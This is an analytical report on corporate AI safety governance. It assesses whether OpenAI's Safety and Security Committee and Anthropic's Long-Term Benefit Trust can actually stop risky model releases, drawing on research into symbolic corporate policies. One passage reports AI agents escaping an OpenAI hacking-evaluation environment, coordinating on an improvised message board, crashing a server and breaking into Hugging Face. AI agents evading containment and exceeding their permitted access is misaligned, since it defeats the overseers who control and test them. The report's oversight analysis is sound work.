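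Some of the clearest evidence that companies adopt policies without carrying them out comes from corporate finance, because researchers can compare what a company announced with what it later did. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) that many large American corporations adopted plans linking the chief executive's pay to long-term results, then made little or no use of them.

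*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) followed large corporations under pressure to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A buyback returns cash to shareholders instead of leaving it for managers to spend. Some companies announced a buyback programme but didn't carry it out. This was more common where top executives had more power over the board, and where a company's leaders had reason to know, from their own experience or contacts at other firms, that they could get away with it.

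The result about powerful executives is probably the most relevant one for AI. It suggests that a company's safety policy is less reliable when its directors can't stand up to its chief executive. Outsiders would find it harder to notice an AI company ignoring its safety policy, though, because safety reviews, unlike buybacks, don't appear in the accounts.

Committees look more effective in research on diversity policies. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, combined federal workforce records from 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of which diversity measures each had adopted and when. It examined whether the share of women and Black employees in management changed after an employer adopted a measure. The broadest gains came after employers made someone responsible for the results, for example by appointing a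 committee or full-time staff. Training managers to recognise their biases was among the least effective measures, although it worked better where employers had also assigned responsibility.

So a committee can matter even in the field where Edelman found so much symbolism. But the measures were not assigned at random, so employers who appointed a committee may already have been more committed. Employers also reported the make-up of their workforce to the government, so a committee could tell from the figures if it was achieving nothing. An AI safety committee has no comparable figure, so making somebody responsible may help less.

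### What staff in AI report

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI programmes at technology companies. Most found their colleagues friendly and even eager to help, but still struggled to get products changed. Senior managers set launch dates to impress investors, and product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. One former ethics worker said that no vice president would back her team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

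Performance measures made it even harder for safety work to change decisions. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that slowing the platform down would lose the company less money than not doing so. He never saw strong enough evidence. The company would carry on unless someone proved the harm, so every uncertainty favoured the product. The intern also had three bosses in three months, and whenever the company reorganised, other staff lost relationships they had spent a long time building.

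A director at another large company told the interviewers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because ethical issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racially biased algorithms. His answer illustrates the confidence Meyer and Rowan described. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about their companies' responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

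These samples are small and unrepresentative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people for the interviews, and many refused, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Most of the problems the interviewees discussed concerned fairness in commercial products. A group that reviews catastrophic risks might get more attention from a chief executive, or it might meet the same resistance at a higher level. A few interviewees worked at companies with mandatory impact assessments, where a committee had to approve sensitive uses, and they mostly spoke well of this. That agrees with Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's result about assigning responsibility.

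The ethics staff thought product managers had the power to decide. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs. The interviewees tended to see themselves as upholding standards that others had set, and they thought that specialist teams or senior managers made the ethical decisions. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If engineers leave these decisions to product managers, and product managers leave them to their superiors, a company can have many people responsible for ethics without any of them making the decisions.

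About 80% of the survey respondents had taken at least one step towards using AI responsibly, but inexpensive steps were more common. Some 47% had protected data privacy, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The odds of adversarial testing were about 14 times as high where the employer had a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues overstate this when they say a policy made testing 14 times more likely. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, odds 14 times as high would mean about 42% of people with a policy did it, whereas 14 times as likely would mean 70%.

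That is still a large difference, but the policies may not have caused it. Each respondent described both the employer's policies and their own practices, and a careful employer would tend to have more of both. Few of the respondents are likely to work for frontier developers, and Google funded the research. The results suggest that written policies go together with more safety activity. More importantly, none of the eight practices in the survey was delaying or refusing a launch, so the results don't show whether anyone was able to stop a product.

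The evidence on one frontier company, OpenAI, is mostly about its language. Wilfley and colleagues found the word "ethics" or a variant in 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website and in 31 of 180 research publications. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. The website article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, and used it only in his previous job title. The researchers conclude that there was significant ethics washing. But word counts can't establish decoupling, because that also requires measuring what the company does. OpenAI might prefer the word "safety" because it has lost interest in fairness, or because "safety" better describes its staff's work.

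### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Ethics washing can help a company avoid regulation as well as improve its reputation. Green argues that it comes easily to technology companies because their ethical principles are vague, nobody enforces them, and commercial incentives shape how staff apply them. He thinks people should argue less about whether ethics is desirable and more about who gets to define it. This adds to the theory of decoupling because a company that writes its own definition of safety could keep every promise in its framework even if the framework leaves out the harms that most worry its critics.

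Bietti (2021), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics against dismissing moral reasoning because companies have abused its language. In reply to critics who say AI needs law and not ethics, Bietti argues that people can't write or interpret laws without making moral judgements. With the employers Edelman studied, for example, somebody had to decide what counted as discrimination, and much of that job fell to managers where the law was vague.

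Bietti considers corporate ethics efforts "by and large wrong". In her view, ethical inquiry loses moral value the more people pursue it for other purposes, such as reputation or profit. She asks whether an ethics board can constrain a company's pursuit of profit, and thinks a diverse membership doesn't show that it can. Ali and colleagues are a little more hopeful about ethics staff. They call the usual picture of ethics washing too simple because these staff sometimes get products changed, though their success depends heavily on whom they know and how well they persuade.

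### How a symbolic body can become a real one

People hired for appearance's sake may take their jobs seriously. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American elementary school where accountability policies had little effect in the classroom until a new principal began to enforce them. This change, which Hallett calls recoupling, caused turmoil among teachers who were used to working in their own way. Similarly, an AI safety body that begins to change decisions will probably provoke complaints from product teams, so the friendliness that Ali and colleagues heard about may not be a good sign.

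According to Smith and colleagues' summary of research on other organisations, recoupling (bringing practice back into line with stated policy) usually needs either outside pressure, such as regulation, audits or public scrutiny, or commitment from senior management. A crisis can create both, because it attracts outsiders' attention and frightens executives.

Staff can partly link a safety body to a company's decisions on their own initiative. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product, which almost everyone could support. Methods like this are fragile, and they may also fail when the safer choice makes the product worse or delays it, which is when a safety body is most needed. Another interviewee quit the company where he had started the ethics programme because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have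 to become a whistleblower without any protection. If the link depends on such people, a company can break it by letting them leave, without abolishing the body.

### Telling the two apart

Outsiders may see much the same committee, policy and occasional delay whether a safety body is symbolic or has gained real influence. The company's response to bad test results would be more informative. Suppose it has considered 20 launches, and in eight of them the model failed an internal safety test. If it delayed two of those eight models and three of the 12 that passed, it delayed 25% of each group, and the test results apparently made no difference. If it delayed six of the eight and three of the 12, the rates are 75% and 25%, and the results evidently affected its decisions.

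The committee might still have made no difference, because management might have delayed the failing models without it. One way to check is to compare these launches with those from before the committee existed. Another is to find out what management planned to do before the committee saw the results.

Unannounced delays are especially good evidence. A company that only wants legitimacy has little to gain from an expensive delay that nobody hears about, though it might still want to avoid an accident. The years after a scandal are also informative, because if recoupling is under way, practice should keep moving closer to policy after press coverage fades.

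None of these comparisons would reveal a useless test, because a company can respond faithfully to meaningless results. For ordinary harms, researchers could check whether models that passed the test went on to cause less harm than models that failed. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison, so the practical check is to let independent testers look for dangers that the company's own tests missed.

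## Who can stop a model release at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop him. Its chair has testified that the committee has twice formally asked for a delay. A contract that OpenAI hasn't published probably determines whether the committee can also stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company.

### From test results to a launch

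OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out most of the steps in deciding whether to release a model. Evaluators test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses their results to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are strong enough. It then sends a recommendation to the chief executive or his delegate.

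OpenAI has two boards. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the other board governs the public benefit corporation, which builds and sells the models. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

| Step | Who proposes | Who decides | Are training and internal use covered? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's risk | Evaluators | SAG | Yes | Management |
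| Choosing safeguards and launching | SAG | Chief executive or his delegate | Yes | Management |
| Reviewing a launch | Management | SSC | The SSC oversees development, but its explicit power to halt covers releases | The Foundation, or California's attorney general in court |
| Replacing the business's directors | Foundation directors | The Foundation's board | Indirectly | The Foundation, or California's attorney general in court |

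The SAG is the least independent of the bodies that review management's plans, because OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can reject its advice. But it sees the evidence early and in detail. The SSC can veto a release but sees much less of the evidence, so its authority in practice depends heavily on whether it learns of the SAG's doubts.

### How the committee got its veto

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after its board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. Executives would make the decisions, but the board would hold "the right to reverse" them. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would send its reports to the board and management at the same time, so directors wouldn't have to wait for executives to pass them on.

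In September 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) part of the authority over model releases. Management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would oversee launches together with the full board, "including having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". A delay could last indefinitely if the concerns were never addressed. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could order a delay if the other directors objected.

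In October 2025 the committee's powers became part of OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. OpenAI had first proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings then agreed not to object to the new plan on the condition that OpenAI accept a list of commitments.

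The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more explicit than the 2024 announcement. Under it, the committee itself can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (2025), Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. He is probably right about the veto, but OpenAI now owes that promise to somebody outside the company.

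The memorandum also entitles the committee to an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. This may matter more than the power to halt, because the business would have to wait for the committee's approval before acting. The business and the Foundation were to set out this right in a separate contract and send the contract to California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, points out that OpenAI has never published the contract or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter.

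On such matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The rule is unusually strong for a business, but it doesn't require caution. A director could vote to release a risky model because they sincerely believe humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. An outsider would find it hard to tell that argument from a commercial one.

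### Training and internal use

The committee's role covers "model development and deployment", so it can review how OpenAI trains its models. It is less clear whether the committee can order a training run to stop. Halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum names, and a lawyer for the business could argue that the committee's powers go no further. A lawyer for the committee could reply that pausing a training run counts as a safeguard, and that the committee's approval right covers development too.

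The Preparedness Framework gives clearer protection at these earlier stages. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework covers models OpenAI uses internally and calls for a halt to further development at the highest level of danger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because the framework required it. But the framework initially leaves such decisions to management, and OpenAI can rewrite it.

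A veto over releases would have been little use in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, describes several earlier chances to intervene. In May a team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

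Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. That is a reasonable job for it, but it might have done more good in June. If the committee learns about models mainly when management wants to release them, it will miss dangers that arise during testing.

### Who could go to court

California's attorney general has the clearest route to enforcement. Under the attorney general's memorandum with OpenAI, the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

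The right to be notified doesn't let the attorney general withhold permission, though. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period, whereas the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in control of the business. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review transactions of that kind, but not to review a disputed launch. If the Foundation tried to abolish the committee's veto, Bonta's best argument would probably be that the committee "will continue to have" this authority under the agreement.

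An attorney general would also have to find out about a dispute before the launch. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum requires no such meetings with the SSC. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance, but that notice wouldn't necessarily reveal that management had ignored a warning about a model.

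The Foundation could act sooner by enforcing its contract with the business or replacing the business's directors. But as of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the business's board. In a serious conflict, they would have to enforce a contract against a business they also govern. When the restructuring went through, CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, and OpenAI didn't respond.

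The agreements try to reduce this overlap. The SSC's chair can't sit on the business's board, and within a year of the restructuring at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. However, two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board still can't outvote the rest.

### Part-time directors and other people's staff

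When OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, Altman was a member, so the chief executive helped to oversee his own decisions. He left that year. The reorganised committee had four members:

- Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

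The committee's members are well qualified to question management about computer science, security and law, but they are part-time. O'Brien reported in November 2025 that the three members other than Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board. The California memorandum doesn't give committee members fixed terms or protect them from removal, so whether they keep their seats depends on the other Foundation directors. Two of those directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Each runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer, so they have business reasons to want a good relationship with OpenAI, though this doesn't mean they would vote for an unsafe release.

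The committee appears to have no staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any Foundation employee who works on overseeing the business. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Elon Musk's lawyer told a jury that they mainly worked on grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business "ensures safety".

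Kolter has described far greater resources inside the business, testifying at trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams for safeguards, evaluations and other tasks (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The committee can question some of them, and its chair can attend the business's board meetings and receive any safety information the directors get. But the safety staff work for the management that the committee oversees, and the directors also depend largely on management for their information.

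The committee could get more help if the Foundation insisted. Under the memorandum, the business must provide employees and access to its research free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So a shortage of staff would be at least partly the Foundation's choice. An evaluator on loan from the business would be less independent than one the Foundation hired, but would still help the committee learn the facts for itself.

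### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, a prominent critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire staff, but he thought the commitments might be "just the words on paper".

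Six months later, Kolter testified in a lawsuit that Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company over its turn towards profit. Kolter said there had been two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which had sometimes delayed a model too. He said the committee had met no pushback.

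This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real authority. The informal delays may be more informative than the formal ones, because they suggest that the committee treats missing evidence as a reason to wait. The testimony also makes it hard to argue that the committee has approved everything submitted to it.

It is hard to tell how much those delays affected OpenAI, because Kolter did not say publicly which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. If the committee held up a flagship model for two months, it must have considerable power, but delaying a minor update by a few days would require much less. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse.

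### A sceptic joins the committee

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. On the day he announced it, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he describes these estimates as his own judgement rather than the output of a precise model. He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

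A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose someone with Christiano's views. He can also understand technical evidence without much help, which matters more on a committee that lacks staff. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the problem, but that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He wants outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify, but they can verify very little at the SSC.

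His statement mentions only the nonprofit board. If he isn't also on the business's board, he is the second Foundation-only director that OpenAI promised California it would have by late October 2026. He is still one of several members, and management could appoint a sceptic in good faith and later find his objections intolerable. OpenAI's overseers had trouble with management well before the SSC existed.

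### The Deployment Safety Board

Before the SSC, OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company deployed them. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't consider that model a great danger. She worried about the precedent and wanted processes that people followed reliably before the stakes got higher.

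The second dispute was inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. This was presumably the same board, since its job was to review models before release. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

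Both witnesses gave evidence in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't establish whose account of the safety board was accurate, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

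If the testimony is right, Microsoft went ahead without the board, and Altman gave a senior colleague a reason to think the board's review was unnecessary. A safety body can lose its authority this way, without losing a vote, whenever someone else decides which cases it sees. The SSC might have the same problem if management decides which planned actions count as safety and security matters. The approval right may then cover less than it appears to.

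### The board that dismissed Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, an even stronger power than a veto. It dismissed Sam Altman on the 17th, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had spent months gathering evidence against him. According to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), other directors and executives later testified about Altman's resistance to the board's oversight and his alleged dishonesty.

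Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, said in testimony reported by Courthouse News, "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed." The board could still dismiss Altman, but it had to do so without a clear case to present to employees and investors.

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The directors had no comparable means of pressure. Within days, Altman returned and most of the directors who had voted against him left. D'Angelo stayed and now sits on the SSC. Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board. Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

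The directors dismissed the chief executive after a breakdown in trust, not to stop a model, so the episode was not a failed safety veto. Delaying one model is also a much smaller demand than removing a popular chief executive, so the SSC may never face that kind of revolt. The directors' new obligations to the attorneys general would also give them a better answer to investors than their predecessors had.

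### Teams that OpenAI dissolved or reorganised

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) needs people inside OpenAI who know about a model's dangers and have time to investigate them. Since 2024, OpenAI has dissolved or reorganised several teams whose names suggested they did this work.

| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling highly capable AI | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
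| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for such systems | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting OpenAI's mission | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | OpenAI reorganised its work; the *Financial Times* reported that it closed the team in late July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

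Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two of its safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Kolter testified that other teams were now doing some of those teams' research. That may be true, and it can make sense for a company to move researchers closer to the people who build its models.

Unlike the first three teams, Preparedness had a formal part in approving releases, because its assessments feed into the SAG's judgement. What happens to it therefore matters most to release decisions. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had divided Preparedness's work by subject among existing teams. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to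 Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts are closer than they first seem. Constantin notes that the division of responsibilities isn't in dispute and that OpenAI rejects the word "disbanded". Constantin worries that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. The SAG may lose very little if Jain's office combines the assessments well. Otherwise, the SAG could receive three separate reports that each look acceptable but miss a danger involving more than one field. The continued use of the name "Preparedness" doesn't show how well the assessments are being combined.

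### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

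A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that they described as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI: the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They didn't explain what the Mission Advisory Council does or whether it can make anyone act. The California memorandum doesn't mention the council, so any authority it has must come from somewhere else.

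They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They also asked it to preserve "monitorability", the ability to detect what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. Finally, they asked for clear rules about how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that employees don't have to guess what could get them fired.

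OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers gave more detailed explanations. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which the letter says he had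 discussed with directors and senior executives. All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. A company has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, and employees can break its rules while doing useful safety work. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know which rule their colleague broke. This is a practical problem for the SSC as well as a question of fairness, because the SSC relies on these employees to learn what management hasn't included in its briefings.

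OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The SSC keeps its proceedings confidential, so it may have questioned management about the dismissals without outsiders knowing. The published agreements give it no explicit say over who works on safety, but it can review OpenAI's safety practices, which surely include how the company treats employees who report dangers. A public reply from the committee would at least tell the remaining staff whether they could bring a concern to it directly.

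## What power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it can't halt a release itself. Directors oversee everything a company does, so the trustees could in principle influence training and internal use as well as releases. But the directors make their own decisions, and Anthropic's founders and employees, voting together, can apparently overrule the trustees.

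### One share and four seats

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders could still elect directors who never do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust as Anthropic's main addition to this legal form.

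The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which only lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. It carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of directors the Trust could elect was to grow as the company reached certain dates and funding milestones. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, noted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the Trust would be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027.

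By October 2026 the Trust had filled four seats and lost one of its appointees.

| Director | Background | Joined | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent, a data company | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
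| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

Liddell's place in the table rests on an inference. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported that Anthropic had named him to the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops inferred by elimination that the Trust must have chosen him.

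When Narasimhan joined, the Trust's appointees held four of the seven board seats. Kreps left about a month later, which left three Trust appointees among six directors. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. In July, Yoshino and Lemos wrote that Trust-appointed directors held a majority, which was true of the seats the Trust controlled but not of the directors then sitting.

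With one seat empty, the Trust's directors no longer had a majority on Anthropic's board. They could outvote the other directors four to three when all seven seats were filled, but the vacancy left three on each side, and the company's certificate of incorporation normally let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by appointing someone, and it's odd that they took more than four months to do so.

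### Who the trustees are and what they hear

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the chief executive can't replace a trustee at will. But a trustee who wants another term needs the other trustees' support. Yoshino and Lemos object to such short terms, and a longer term would make it easier for a trustee to hold an unpopular view.

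Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust. Recent trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, was one of the first five trustees.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters less than it would for a committee that reviews test results, since the trustees' main job is to choose directors. But they also have to recognise when the directors are wrong. If the directors say a model is safe and some of Anthropic's researchers disagree, the trustees need technical knowledge or advisers they trust.

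The trustees also need to find out about the disagreement. Anthropic must notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops presumes that the notice is meant to let the Trust act through its directors to prevent those actions. Selling customers access to a model is probably not a transfer in this sense, so the trustees may have no right to advance notice of an ordinary launch.

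The safety and risk committee is a more promising source of information. Its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold Trust seats. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience in an industry that must show regulators evidence before it sells a product. He also runs one of the world's largest drug companies, so he must have little time to study language models.

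### What the public listing changed

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its seven founders much more power in shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Ordinary matters, one vote per share |
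| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% stays the same when Anthropic issues more shares. Each founder has one vote on how to use it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so any four of the seven can decide. If they can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The Trust and the founders can therefore choose the entire board between them.

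This protects the Trust from investors who want faster growth, because they can't vote out the founders' directors or the Trust's. The two large technology companies that supply Anthropic's computing power mostly can't vote at all. But it doesn't protect the Trust from the founders, two of whom run the company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a prediction of conflict, but it does make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told.

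The Trust's power has also weakened another check on management as a side effect. Because one shareholder can elect most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares are listed. Such companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

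Anthropic's public offering made it easier for shareholders to sue its directors. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if they think a public benefit corporation's directors have failed to balance the required interests. In a private company, the plaintiffs need 2% of the shares, which would have been worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard gave before the offering. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because judges give directors wide discretion over how they strike the balance.

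### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. An employee testing it believes its safeguards against helping with biological weapons don't work, but management disagrees. Popular AI, citing the prospectus, notes that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they can't order a delay. They would have to go through the steps below. The times are guesses, except for the slow figure for replacing a director, which is based on the seat Kreps left.

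| Step | Who acts | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear about the dispute | Trustees | 1 day | After the release |
| Advise the board and executives | Trustees | 1 day | 1 week |
| Meet and vote on a delay | Directors | 2 days | 1 week |
| Replace directors who voted against it | Trustees | 3 days | More than 4 months |
| Vote again | Directors | 2 days | 1 week |

If the directors agree with the trustees, the release could stop on the fourth day, though management might well give in to the trustees on the second. Anthropic says the Trust's role includes advising the board and company leaders, and executives have good reason to listen to people who can replace most of their board. Outsiders would then see an ordinary postponement and not know that the Trust was involved.

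If the other three directors oppose delaying a model's release, the trustees would need all four of their directors to vote for the delay. If one of the four votes against it, the motion loses 4–3. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, the vote is tied 3–3, and under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could release the model.

The trustees could then remove the director who disagreed with them. But directors have their own legal duties and aren't supposed to vote as the Trust tells them. A replacement would have to understand the evidence within a day or two, and might reasonably conclude that management was right. Even if everything went quickly, the second vote would come on the ninth day, a day before the launch. The trustees would need a suitable candidate ready before the dispute began.

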